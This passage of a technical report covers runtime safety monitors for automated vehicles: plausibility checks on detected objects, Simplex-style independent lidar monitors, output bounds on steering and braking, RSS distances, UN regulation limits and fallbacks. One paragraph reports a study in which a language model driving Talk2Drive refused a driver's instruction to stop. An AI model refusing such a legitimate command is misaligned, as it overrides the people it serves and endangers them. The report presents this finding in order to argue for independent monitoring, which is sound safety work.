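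*A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch, 2020) describes a method that also avoids deleting objects outright. The method, designed for roadside sensors that support automated vehicles, divides belief about an object between "exists", "does not exist" and "unknown". The pedestrian would be within its general speed limit of 80 m/s. A second rule covers objects less than 2 m in both length and width that move faster than 20 m/s. It shifts the belief in "exists" to "unknown", which reduces the probability of existence to about 50%.

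### Evidence from other frames, maps and sensors

A persistence check removes detections that appear only briefly, for example by requiring an object to be detected in at least three of five consecutive frames. If false detections occur at random in 1% of frames, only about one in 100,000 groups of five frames contains three or more. But an advertising board can be mistaken for a pedestrian in every frame, and the check won't remove it. Waiting for the third detection also delays the reaction to real objects by at least 0.2 seconds at ten frames per second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m.

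A tracker's count of an object's detections should continue when the object's class changes. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) summarises the investigation of a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which the perception system ignored a pedestrian because of changes in their classification. A tracker that starts a new count for each class can repeatedly discard a person whom the detector has found in every frame.

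For the map check, Geissler and colleagues multiply an object's plausibility by exp(−D/3.5), where D is its distance from the nearest road in metres. The factor is 1 on the road, 0.37 at 3.5 m and 0.14 at 7 m. The factor suits vehicles on a motorway, but a child running towards the street from a garden 7 m away would also get a factor of 0.14. Engineers should apply it only to vehicles, or at least exempt pedestrians moving towards the road.

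Lidar can test whether something solid is at the reported position. *TruPercept* (2019), a system in which cars share their detections, selects the lidar points in a narrow region around the line from the sensor to the object's centre. If more than 10% of these points are closer to the sensor than the centre is, the object is plausible, since a solid object reflects the beams from its front. If nearly all the points lie behind the centre, the beams passed through the reported position. The check cannot remove a false car reported behind a real lorry, because the lorry reflects the beams before they reach that position.

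Aslam and colleagues compared complete object lists from a camera model and a lidar model, but only within a zone around the car that grows with its speed. They placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the test vehicle's path. The camera model reported a truck, the lidar model assigned no vehicle class, and the car made an emergency stop when the box entered the zone. As with two redundant sensors, the disagreement did not show which model was right, but stopping was sensible either way because there was a box on the road.

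### How many real objects the checks remove

A study of these checks should count both the false detections they remove and the real objects they lose. Vivekanandan and colleagues combined ground contact and tilt with two tests of how well a car's typical shape fits the lidar points and the outline in the image. They applied all four checks to MonoRUn, a network that locates cars from a single camera image, using the public KITTI driving data. Average precision rose by a wide margin. But they present the results as curves and don't give the number of false cars removed or real cars lost. They do show examples of real cars that the method rejected because of motion artefacts and lidar noise.

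They also claim that the method reduced the number of missed cars. A filter that only deletes detections cannot do this, so the improvement may come from the distance limit, if the evaluation also left out cars beyond it. The threshold of 0.5 comes from a different dataset, in which they created false detections by shifting boxes at random, sometimes lifting them off the ground. Real false detections are probably harder to recognise. The full calculation averaged 680 milliseconds per object on an ordinary processor. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 9 m in that time.

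Physical checks may wrongly reject far fewer real pedestrians than SMIRK's check on unfamiliar images did. To find out, a team has to count the false detections removed and the real objects lost at the threshold the car will use, separately for each class and distance.

Geissler and colleagues tested whether implausible objects reveal a faulty sensor. In a simulated motorway with 12 radars, they made one radar report more false objects. The average probability of existence fell in the area that radar covered, as intended. But the number of apparent misses rose at the two neighbouring radars, which could not confirm the false objects. Looking for the sensor with the most misses would therefore have led to the two healthy radars.

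### Objects the model never reported

All these checks start from an entry in the object list. If a detector reports 95 of 100 pedestrians and the checks wrongly delete two, 93 remain, and changing the checks' thresholds cannot recover the five that the detector missed. A second sensor helps find those only if the software also searches its data for objects missing from the first list.

Missed objects can cause serious accidents. Bansal, Kim and colleagues reviewed four fatal collisions involving automated control for which public investigation reports existed. In three of them, the system had not detected a large object in its path: a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash attenuator, the cushion in front of a road barrier. The fourth was the collision in Tempe. Four cases are too few to show how common the problem is, but they do show that even very large objects can be missing from a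 system's list of detected objects.

### Perception Simplex

Bansal, Kim and colleagues propose running a second, simpler detector beside the AI system. The design is based on the Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller that engineers can verify takes over from a complex one when necessary. The second detector only has to find an obstacle, determine which part of the road it blocks, and not overestimate its distance by more than a fixed margin. It does not classify objects, because a car has to avoid a solid obstacle whatever it is.

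It uses Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm that doesn't use a neural network. A lidar sends out beams at different vertical angles. On a flat road, neighbouring beams hit the ground at the same height but different distances, so a line between the two points is level. If the next beam hits something 0.3 m above the road and 1 m further away, the line rises at about 17 degrees. The algorithm treats a change in slope of more than 10 degrees as the start of an obstacle.

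Because the rule is geometric, engineers can calculate which obstacles it will find. The beams spread apart with distance, so the minimum height grows, and a straight line gives a safe bound:

minimum height = a × distance + b

The constants a and b depend on the lidar and its position on the car. The group first published this model in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022). For the lidar on Waymo's cars, the exact bound stays below 0.5 m at distances up to 75 m.

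The distance at which detection is certain then sets a maximum speed:

v = √((a_b × L)² + 2 × a_b × D) − a_b × L

Here a_b is the car's braking deceleration, L is the delay before it brakes and D is the distance available for stopping. For a simulated car with a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 m high, Bansal, Kim and colleagues obtain 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. The stopping distance at that speed is about 21 m. The simulated lidar has a range of 100 m, but its 32 beams are too far apart to guarantee detection beyond that stopping distance.

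The delay of 0.01 seconds is too short. In their own measurements, the detector and the fault handling took up to 48 milliseconds in the worst case, without the wait for the next scan. If the lidar scans ten times a second, a delay of 0.15 seconds is more realistic, and the maximum speed falls to 60 km/h. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², it is about 50 km/h. A requirement based on the dry-road figures could read:

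> On a dry road and at speeds up to 16 m/s, the obstacle monitor shall detect every stationary object in the car's path that is at least 0.75 m high, from a distance of 21 m. If the AI system has not reported the object, the monitor shall apply full braking within 0.15 seconds. The monitor shall meet the ASIL of the safety goal on avoiding collisions.

During driving, the monitor compares the two sets of objects. It brakes if the lidar detector finds an obstacle that the AI system has not reported and the car could collide with it within the time needed to stop. If the AI system has reported the obstacle, the monitor does not intervene. Bansal, Kim and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The monitor brakes until the AI system reports the deer, then releases the brakes, even if a collision follows. This lets the AI system hit the deer to avoid a worse collision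 with another vehicle. But the guarantee therefore does not cover objects that the AI system reports and then misjudges.

The guarantee depends on several other conditions:

- The obstacle stands still or moves away from the car.
- The lidar beams return from the obstacle, which may fail with very dark, reflective or transparent surfaces.
- At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle. For Waymo's main lidar this excludes the nearest 6.7 m, which other sensors have to cover.
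- The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 17 cm at 75 m.

As a rule of thumb, Bansal, Kim and colleagues divide the range by 10 in haze and by 100 in dense fog. With the simulated lidar, a range of 10 m would permit about 44 km/h, and 1 m about 13 km/h. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The detector then groups the points and filters out noise, and these later steps could remove a real obstacle.

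To test the detector on real data, the researchers randomly chose 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison counted 163, or 2.2%, as missed. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to obstacles that the detector had found but split into several parts. If the obstacles were independent, finding no real misses would put the true miss rate below 0.04% with 95% confidence, but many are the same vehicle in successive frames. A reviewer outside the team should repeat the manual inspection.

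### Synergistic Simplex and the use of AI outputs

The monitor is so cautious that it may brake for a parked car in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this unnecessary braking by giving the monitor the lane boundaries that the AI system detects. The monitor still brakes for an unreported obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignores obstacles further away.

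They write that safety standards prohibit a monitor from using AI outputs that nobody can verify. This claim is too strong, since ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI-based monitors, but the concern is justified because an error in the AI system could disable its own monitor. To address it, they sort AI functions by how information flows between each function and the obstacle detector.

| AI function | May the monitor use its output? | Reason |
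|---|---|---|
| Independent of the obstacle detector, such as lane detection | Yes | A missed obstacle does not affect it |
| Upstream, such as shared pre-processing | No | One error could affect both the detector and the monitor |
| Downstream, such as path planning | No | It would create a loop that the proof does not cover |

The guarantee then holds only if the sensors work, the obstacles are stationary and obstacle detection is the only function that fails. If lane detection also fails, the car may be less safe than with the original design. Suppose a lane error leads to an accident in 10% of cases, a missed obstacle does so in 90% of cases without a monitor, and a lane error misleads the monitor half the time. When both functions fail, the probability of an accident is 91% without a monitor, 10% with Perception Simplex and about 51% with Synergistic Simplex. The paper calls the added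 risk marginal, but its size depends on how often a lane error misleads the monitor.

The two functions may also fail together more often than the word "independent" suggests. The definition only requires that neither function uses the other's output, so two functions that share a faulty pre-processing step still count as independent. In the tested system, one end-to-end network outputs both the lanes and the objects, probably using many of the same layers for both. A team that adopts this design should measure how often lane errors and missed obstacles occur in the same frames.

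Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues tested the designs in the CARLA driving simulator and ran each configuration ten times, with stationary obstacles and no other traffic. In every run, the AI system failed to react to the obstacle.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 10 collisions | 10 of 10 routes completed |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions, no routes completed | 1 of 10 routes completed |
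| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions, no routes completed | 7 of 10 routes completed |

The improvement from one completed route to seven is unlikely to be chance, but with only ten runs, the true completion rate could be between about 35% and 93%. The runs also assumed correct lane detection, so they did not test the main new risk.

When the monitor finds an unreported obstacle, it can also pass the position to the path planner, which can steer around it. The network used in CARLA could not accept this information, so the researchers tested the feature in another simulator, nuPlan, with an obstacle in the car's own lane. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. It avoided an emergency stop when the planner started to change lanes before the car entered the monitor's braking zone.

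## Bounding commands and planned paths

The component that plans a car's movement can issue a dangerous command even when its list of objects is correct. Some newer models go straight from camera images to a planned path and produce no object list for software to check. An output bound limits the command or path itself, however it was produced. Carmakers have limited engines in this way for about three decades.

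### The torque limit in engine control

In a drive-by-wire car, a computer replaces the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine. It reads the pedal and sets the engine's torque, or turning force, so a software error could make the car accelerate by itself. Engineers have used a three-level monitoring concept in such systems since the 1990s, according to *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept* (Großmann, Hirz and Fabian, 2016). A working group of the German car industry association VDA wrote the standard version, called E-Gas.

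- Level 1 runs the engine. It calculates the torque from the pedal position, the cruise control, the gearbox and many other inputs.
- Level 2 uses a much simpler calculation to find the highest torque that the driver's input can justify. It also estimates the torque the engine actually delivers. If the actual torque exceeds the permitted torque, it starts a reaction that brings the car to a safe state, such as cutting the power.
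- Level 3 tests the processor on which the other two levels run, with the help of separate hardware that can also cut the power.

Level 2 only needs a limit that a healthy engine control unit never exceeds by much, so it does not have to repeat the complex calculation. Engineers can derive the tolerance from the effect of extra torque on the car. Suppose an electric car has a mass of 1,800 kg, wheels with a radius of 0.33 m and a gearbox that multiplies the motor's torque by nine. An extra 100 newton metres from the motor adds about 1.5 m/s² of acceleration. If evidence shows that drivers easily cope with an unexpected 0.5 m/s², level 2 can tolerate about 33 newton metres above the permitted torque.

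*Development and Comparison of Monitoring Functions for Electric Vehicles* (2013) describes E-Gas as a joint recommendation by manufacturers, alongside ISO 26262. Texas Instruments (2022) considers the concept suitable for other functions too, if it fits their time constraints and their faults can be diagnosed. Skoglund and colleagues propose a battery monitor that follows a similar pattern.

The reference value is the hardest part to transfer to automated driving. In engine control, the pedal shows what the driver wants, and it does not depend on the software that level 2 supervises. A car that steers itself has no such signal, so the limit has to come from physics, the road or the positions of other road users. The hazard is also easier to handle in engine control, where one upper limit is enough because too much torque is dangerous and too little is usually just a nuisance. Steering either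 too much or too little can take the car out of its lane.

### Four forms of bound

| Form | Example | Error that still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Sideways acceleration of at most 3 m/s² | A steady 3 m/s² towards oncoming traffic |
| Rate limit | Sideways acceleration changes by at most 5 m/s² per second | A slow drift out of the lane |
| Duration limit | Braking above 3.5 m/s² lasts at most 0.5 s | Repeated short braking |
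| State-dependent limit | Permitted steering angle shrinks as speed rises | Any error made while the speed signal is too low |

Sideways acceleration equals the speed squared divided by the radius of the curve. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a limit of 3 m/s² allows a radius as small as 25² / 3, or about 208 m. A car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m follows this curve with its front wheels turned by about 0.8 degrees. At 10 m/s, the same limit allows a radius of 33 m and a wheel angle of 4.8 degrees. A fixed limit of 4.8 degrees would suit city traffic, but at 25 m/s it would permit 19 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can deliver. The steering limit therefore has to depend on speed, so the monitor needs a trustworthy speed signal.

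A correct limit on sideways acceleration does not by itself keep the car in its lane. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m on each side. If the AI system steers at the limit of 3 m/s² on a straight road, the car reaches the lane marking after 0.73 seconds. With a rate limit of 5 m/s³, the acceleration takes 0.6 seconds to build up, and the car reaches the marking after 1.0 second. The rate limit gives the driver about 0.3 seconds more, which is useful but often too little for someone who was not expecting to intervene.

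A duration limit works best against braking. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that does not exist, and the monitor ends this after 0.5 seconds, the car has lost 4 m/s. If both cars were travelling at 25 m/s, a driver 25 m behind then closes in at 4 m/s and has about six seconds to react. Without the limit, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard needs 37.5 m more than the car in front to stop, and so hits it.

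The cut-off fails if the AI system still detects the false obstacle and requests braking again. Three such interventions in a row would slow the vehicle by 12 m/s. Engineers should therefore also limit the total speed lost to unconfirmed hard braking, for example to 4 m/s in any ten seconds.

### Clipping a command or rejecting it

When a command exceeds its limit, software can clip it, which means replacing it with the nearest permitted value, or reject it and use something else. Suppose a car enters a curve with a radius of 180 m at 25 m/s. Following the curve takes 3.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration, slightly above the limit of 3 m/s². If the monitor clips the command, the car drifts outwards and reaches the lane marking after about 1.8 seconds. If the monitor rejects the command and the wheels point straight ahead, the car reaches the marking after about 0.7 seconds.

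Clipping is better here, but the car still leaves its lane unless it slows down. At 23.2 m/s (84 km/h), the curve needs exactly 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration. A steering bound therefore needs a matching speed bound that takes effect before the curve.

Clipping is the wrong reaction to nonsense. If the model requests 30 m/s² to the left, which no car can achieve, clipping turns this into a real swerve at 3 m/s². The size of the request shows that something has failed, and even its direction is no longer reliable. A monitor can combine both reactions, as in this illustrative scheme:

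| Requested sideways acceleration | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 m/s² | Pass on unchanged |
| Above 3 and up to 4 m/s², for less than 0.3 s | Clip to 3 m/s² and reduce speed |
| Above 4 m/s², or above 3 m/s² for longer | Reject, briefly hold the last valid command and start the fallback |

The monitor should also report the value it applied back to the AI system. If the model plans as though the car had followed a request that the monitor changed, it will plan the next one from the wrong position.

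Clipping a whole path is riskier than clipping a single command. Suppose a planned path moves the car 3.5 m to the left around an obstacle, with constant lateral acceleration to the left for the first half of the manoeuvre and to the right for the second. At 6 m/s², this takes 1.5 seconds, or 38 m at 25 m/s. If the acceleration is clipped to 3 m/s², the manoeuvre takes 2.2 seconds and 54 m. The car would then hit an obstacle 45 m ahead that the original path would have avoided. Software that changes a path must check the result for collisions again, or reject the original and request another.

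### Limits in UN regulations

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's economic commission for Europe, covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake while the driver supervises. Its original text, in force since 22 September 2024, contains these limits:

| Quantity | Cars and vans | Buses and heavier goods vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sideways acceleration the manufacturer may specify for lane keeping | 3 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
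| Sideways jerk, averaged over half a second | 5 m/s³ | 5 m/s³ |
| Speed up to which the system assists | Highest speed limit in the country | Highest speed limit in the country |
| Acceleration and braking | No figure; "manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic" | No figure; same wording |

In the first row, the manufacturer specifies a value of up to 3 m/s², and the car must not unintentionally cross a lane marking at sideways accelerations up to that value. This requirement describes what the lane keeping must be able to do as well as what it may do. Strictly read, it does not require a monitor that cuts off every request above 3 m/s².

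The limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, also permits sudden changes in acceleration. It caps average jerk at 5 m/s³ over half a second, so acceleration may change by up to 2.5 m/s² in any half second, even in a single step. In the straight-road example, such a step would bring the car to the lane marking after about 0.8 seconds, compared with 1.0 second if jerk never exceeded 5 m/s³. A monitor that runs every 10 milliseconds can enforce the stricter limit by allowing acceleration to change by at most 0.05 m/s² per cycle.

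The regulation also affects the choice between clipping and rejecting. When the system reaches its limits and a front tyre starts to cross a marking, it must avoid suddenly withdrawing steering support and continue to help as far as possible. A monitor that switches off steering support after every excessive steering request would conflict with this. UNECE also lists limiting the steering output among the ways to keep the car controllable for the driver.

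The regulation treats braking in normal driving separately from braking in emergencies. It defines a risk of imminent collision as one that braking below 5 m/s² cannot avoid. The vehicle must have an automatic emergency braking system, which for cars and vans must meet Regulation No 152, and the driver assistance system must not suppress its braking. A braking cap on the AI system that assists the driver therefore must not apply to the emergency system's commands. If both systems share one braking interface, the monitor must identify which of them sent each command.

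A steering limit can depend on conditions. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*, an entry about Regulation No 79 on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a 2020 proposal to allow lateral acceleration of up to 4 m/s² at speeds up to 60 km/h, falling linearly to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h. The higher limit would have applied only above 4 °C and without heavy rain. At 60 km/h, raising the limit from 3 to 4 m/s² reduces the radius of the tightest permitted curve from 93 m to 69 m. But the monitor would have to read a rain sensor and a thermometer, and a failed rain sensor could leave the higher limit in place on a wet road. The monitor should therefore use the lower limit whenever either signal is missing or implausible.

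According to GlobalAutoRegs, the expert from the Netherlands opposed a revised version in February 2021 because it could confuse drivers about what the system was doing and lead them to rely on it too much. France, the United Kingdom and the European Commission supported the revision, and the UN working party put it on hold.

How engineers measure the acceleration also matters. A 2020 amendment to Regulation No 79 requires at least 100 measurements a second in dynamic tests, specifies filters and requires the sensor's position to be stated, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments*. On a banked road, an accelerometer also registers part of gravity, so a cross slope of 5% shifts its reading by about 0.5 m/s², a sixth of the limit. A monitor that calculates the acceleration from speed and steering angle avoids this error but does not detect sliding tyres.

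These rules change often. The UN adopted a first series of amendments to Regulation No 171, which covers manoeuvres that the system starts by itself (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). The working party approved a draft second series in January 2026, although Norway feared that driver assistance was coming too close to automated driving. In March 2026 the UN also adopted a new series for Regulation No 79 so that authorities can approve automated vehicles, including ones without manual controls. Anyone writing a requirement that cites one of these regulations should name the series of amendments and check the figures in that text.

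### A minimum distance to the car ahead

A limit on acceleration applies equally on an empty road and behind a lorry. A path check also considers the surroundings. The best-known rule of this kind is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. It defines the distance a car must keep so that it can stop without hitting the car ahead, even if that car brakes hard without warning:

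d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the time the rear car needs to respond. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at rate a for the whole response time and then brakes at only b_min, while the front car brakes at b_max from the start. The last term is the front car's stopping distance, which the rear car can use too. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

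Suppose both cars drive at 25 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 12.75 m while it responds and 84.5 m while it brakes. The front car needs 39 m to stop, so the required distance is 58 m. The check rejects any planned path that brings the car within 40 m of the one ahead.

| Assumed braking of the rear car (b_min) | Required distance | Time gap |
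|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s² | 70 m | 2.8 s |
| 4 m/s² | 58 m | 2.3 s |
| 6 m/s² | 30 m | 1.2 s |
| 8 m/s² | 16 m | 0.6 s |

The proof behind the formula is sound, but its value depends on these assumptions. An engineer who chooses 8 m/s² gets a small distance that is safe only if the car always brakes that hard. On a wet road that allows 5 m/s², a car at the calculated 16 m could hit the car in front unless the road also limits how hard the front car can brake. The table also shows that if an output bound limits all braking by the AI system to 3.5 m/s², and nothing else in the car can brake harder, the required distance rises to 70 m. Few drivers leave that much space on a busy motorway, and other cars would keep moving into the gap.

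For a lane change, software has to apply the formula twice, once with the automated car following the car ahead in the new lane and once with the car behind following the automated car. If all three drive at 25 m/s and b_min is 4 m/s², the gap in the new lane has to be about 121 m, including 5 m for the automated car's length. With a b_min of 6 m/s², it is about 65 m.

The check also depends on perception. If the AI system overestimates the speed of the car ahead by 2 m/s, the required distance in the first example falls from 58 m to 52 m. If it misses the car, the software has no car to apply the formula to and accepts the path. A path check therefore needs its own source of obstacle data, such as the independent lidar detector in Perception Simplex.

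### Checking against every reachable position

The distance formula covers cars that follow each other in a lane. A more general method calculates all the positions that other road users could reach while the car follows its planned path, and rejects the path if the car might be in one of those positions at the same time as another road user.

Suppose a car in the next lane drives at 20 m/s, can brake at 8 m/s² and can accelerate at 4 m/s². After one second it is between 16 and 22 m farther along the road. After three seconds it is between 25 m farther, if it braked to a stop, and 78 m farther, if it accelerated throughout. The uncertainty grows from 6 m to 53 m, so a check that looks far ahead would reject almost every path in traffic.

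Engineers can solve this by checking only a short section of the path and an emergency stop at the end of it. The car may drive the section if both are free of collisions. While it does so, the software checks the next section in the same way. If that section fails the check, the car makes the emergency stop that the software has already checked. Because the car always has a checked stop available, the planner can be as complex as its developers like.

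Sideways movement and pedestrians are harder to handle. Suppose a pedestrian stands 3 m from the car's path and could start running at 5 m/s at any moment, reaching the path in 0.6 seconds. If the car brakes at 7.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.15 seconds, it must drive at 24 km/h or less to always be able to either stop in time or get past first. The real limit is lower because this figure ignores the car's length. Under this rule, the car would have to drive this slowly next to every occupied pavement.

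To make the method practical, engineers assume that other road users follow basic traffic rules. They assume, for example, that pedestrians stay on the pavement unless they move towards the road, and that cars stay in their lanes unless they signal or drift. The method then guarantees that the car does not cause a collision as long as the others follow these rules. A child who runs into the road without warning breaks the assumption. Requirements should list these assumptions next to the limits, because the assumptions determine which accidents the check does not cover.

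### Rule-based cages around learned components

In simulations at the University of Surrey in 2019, a neural network controlled a car's speed while two rule-based safety cages limited its commands. In critical situations, the cages replaced the network's command with a more cautious one. They prevented forward collisions and did not interrupt normal motorway driving. The researchers also retrained the network on the interventions, which made it more robust. The tests covered only speed control in simulation, where the software knows the exact distance to the car ahead.

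Later work has tried to generate such monitors automatically from written rules. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, write the rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured values may change over time. The letter G means "always" and F with a time interval means "at some point within that time". A rule for the minimum distance could read:

G (distance < d → F[0, 0.1] (braking ≥ 4))

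In words, whenever the distance falls below the required value d, the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more within 0.1 seconds. A program turns such a formula into monitoring code. Anyone writing a rule in this notation has to specify the condition, the threshold and the time, but may still choose the wrong ones.

Yang and Wang tested their method on a pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator, so the test covered perception rather than motion. The rule required that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed in 31, and the monitor detected 29 of these failures. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, although Yang and Wang note that the true rate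 could be as high as 3.6%.

Yang and Wang defined failure with largely the same rule that the monitor enforced, so the test gives little evidence about other kinds of failure. For example, in both failures that the monitor missed, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule covered only objects already classified as pedestrians. They propose a new rule that no real pedestrian may be classified as a statue, but an object's true class is available only in the simulator. A car would need a rule based on something it can measure, such as whether a "statue" moves. Rules for commands and paths have the same limit, since a monitor can enforce only rules written in terms of signals the car has.

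### Models that output a path or a driving command

NVIDIA, which sells computers and software for automated driving, describes in its *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* a shift from separate components for perception, prediction and planning to single large models that turn sensor data into a path. The company argues that developers can still supervise such a model, and it recommends combining generative AI with guardrails and good uncertainty estimates. Its safety system Halos, announced in March 2025, includes an "algorithmic safety layer". The report's introduction gives no rules or limits for this layer, so it supports the idea of a separate checker but gives no evidence of how well one works.

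The earlier checks suggest that a rule-based checker for such a model would have to calculate speed, acceleration and curvature from the path, compare them with the limits, and use a map to test whether the path stays on the road. It would also have to compare the path with obstacles from an independent detector and confirm that the car could still stop at the end of the path. None of these steps requires access to the model's internal values.

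Rounding can make the first step inaccurate. A path is usually a list of positions at fixed intervals, and the checker calculates acceleration from three successive points. If the points are 0.1 seconds apart and the model rounds them to the nearest centimetre, the calculated acceleration can be wrong by up to 2 m/s², which is most of the permitted 3 m/s². With points 0.5 seconds apart, the error is below 0.1 m/s², but the check can miss a short, sharp steering movement between them. Finer rounding solves the problem while keeping the points 0.1 seconds apart.

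Language models raise further difficulties. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tested Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns a driver's spoken words into vehicle commands. The study ran the program with four language models and 30 spoken commands, ten each for a motorway, a junction and a car park. Some models answered in under 0.1 seconds, while others took many seconds. The resulting vehicle commands contained consistent errors, and one model refused an instruction to stop.

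The study was meant to show that such failures exist, not how often they occur. An output bound can limit a wrong acceleration, and a time limit can reject a late command. At 25 m/s, a car travels 100 m during a four-second delay, so even a correct steering command may be dangerous by the time it arrives. But a bound does not help if the model refuses an instruction to stop, just as a braking cap does not help with a missed stop sign. The driver's instruction to stop should reach the brakes by a route that does not involve the language model.

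Developers often guide these models with plain-text instructions, such as a speed the car must not exceed. These instructions are not output bounds, because the model that might make the mistake is also the one that has to follow them. Feakins and colleagues note that others have compared this to a fox guarding the henhouse. They consider monitoring during operation more important for these models than for purpose-built ones, because outside companies train these models and carmakers have little control over how they do it. But they leave the monitoring part of their own safety argument incomplete, because it is unclear how a safety monitor would operate.

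### Whether a bound can be wide enough and still safe

The main objection to output bounds is that emergencies require extreme commands, and a bound that allows them also allows the same commands at the wrong moment. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 25 m/s needs a lateral acceleration of 6 m/s² to move 3.5 m sideways within 38 m and avoid the obstacle. A bound of 3 m/s² would prevent that manoeuvre, but a constant bound of 6 m/s² would let a false command push the car over the lane marking in about half a second. No fixed bound prevents both failures, because the same command can be right or wrong depending on what is on the road.

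A monitor can instead use a narrow bound by default and widen it when a separate source confirms the emergency. For braking, with illustrative figures, the requirement might read:

> The monitor shall limit braking requested by the AI system to 3.5 m/s², except as follows. It shall permit up to 9 m/s² while the independent obstacle detector reports an object that the car would otherwise hit. Without such a report, the monitor shall permit braking above 3.5 m/s² for at most 0.5 seconds, and such braking shall reduce speed by at most 4 m/s in any ten seconds.

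The half second lets the car start braking while the detector checks for an obstacle. A full-length false emergency stop now requires the AI system and the detector to be wrong at the same time. Suppose the AI system makes a false request every 1,000 hours, and the detector wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of these. If the errors are independent, a false full stop happens once in a million hours. As with redundant sensors, a shared cause of error can make this much more frequent. If spray from a lorry causes 5% of the AI system's false requests and also triggers a false confirmation each time, a false full stop happens about once in 20,000 hours.

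This protection can cause a collision when the second source is wrong. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of a car at 50 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s², the car stops after 12 m. If the obstacle detector misses the pedestrian, the monitor reduces the braking to 3.5 m/s² after half a second, and the car hits them at about 21 km/h. If the pedestrian is 20 m ahead, the car still stops just in time. The team has to compare how often the detector misses real obstacles with how often the AI system reports obstacles that aren't there, and adjust the 0.5-second delay to balance the two risks.

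Emergency steering is harder to confirm than emergency braking. Both require evidence of an obstacle ahead, but before a swerve the monitor also needs evidence that the space beside the car is free and will stay free, which requires a path check with its assumptions about other drivers. A team can avoid this problem by keeping the sideways limit narrow at all times and allowing only emergency braking. This makes little difference at 25 m/s, where the car needs about 39 m to stop at 8 m/s² and 38 m to swerve at 6 m/s², ignoring any delay. At 35 m/s (126 km/h), it needs 77 m to stop but only 53 m to swerve. If the car detects an obstacle between those two distances, it could steer around it but cannot stop in time.

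## Choosing what the vehicle does when a check fails

When a monitor rejects an image or a command, something else has to steer and brake the moving car. If that fallback is more dangerous than the error, the check makes the car less safe. In SMIRK, for example, a false alarm from the monitor cancels braking for a real pedestrian. Engineers therefore have to justify the fallback as carefully as the threshold that triggers it.

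### Five fallbacks and their conditions

| Fallback | Condition for using it | Example of a situation it cannot handle |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last good value | The quantity changes slowly, and the software limits how long it holds the value | The car ahead brakes hard |
| Switch to another sensor or a simpler function | The replacement is already running and does not share the cause of the failure | Dense fog affects both camera and lidar |
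| Reduce speed | The remaining sensors can see as far as the car needs to stop | The car loses all view of the road |
| Hand over to the driver | The driver is attentive, or the car can drive safely until they are | The driver is asleep |
| Stop in a safe place | Steering, brakes and some view of the road work until the car stands still | A tunnel has no hard shoulder |

How long the software can hold a value depends on how quickly the signal can change. Suppose the software stops detecting the car ahead and assumes the car continues at its last speed. If that car brakes at 8 m/s², its assumed position is wrong by 0.4 m after 0.3 seconds, by 4 m after one second and by 16 m after two. A battery's temperature hardly changes in two seconds, so the software can hold it much longer.

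A replacement function usually has its own limits. In Perception Simplex, the simulated car's lidar detector could guarantee a stop for a 0.75 m obstacle only at speeds up to 64 km/h. A car that switches to such a detector at 100 km/h also has to slow to 64 km/h. Braking at 3 m/s², this takes about 3.3 seconds and 76 m, and the guarantee does not apply until then.

Stopping takes even longer. A gentle stop from 25 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 12.5 seconds and 156 m, and the car may have to change lanes to reach the hard shoulder. Stopping in the lane requires less of the car's sensors, but it leaves a stationary vehicle in traffic. Engineers can combine the fallbacks in a sequence, as in this requirement with illustrative figures:

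> If the input check has rejected the camera image for 0.25 seconds, the vehicle shall switch to the lidar detector within 0.1 seconds and slow to 50 km/h at no more than 3 m/s². If the camera image has not recovered after 10 seconds, the vehicle shall stop on the hard shoulder or, if it cannot reach one, in its lane with the hazard lights on.

### Why switching off depends on the driver

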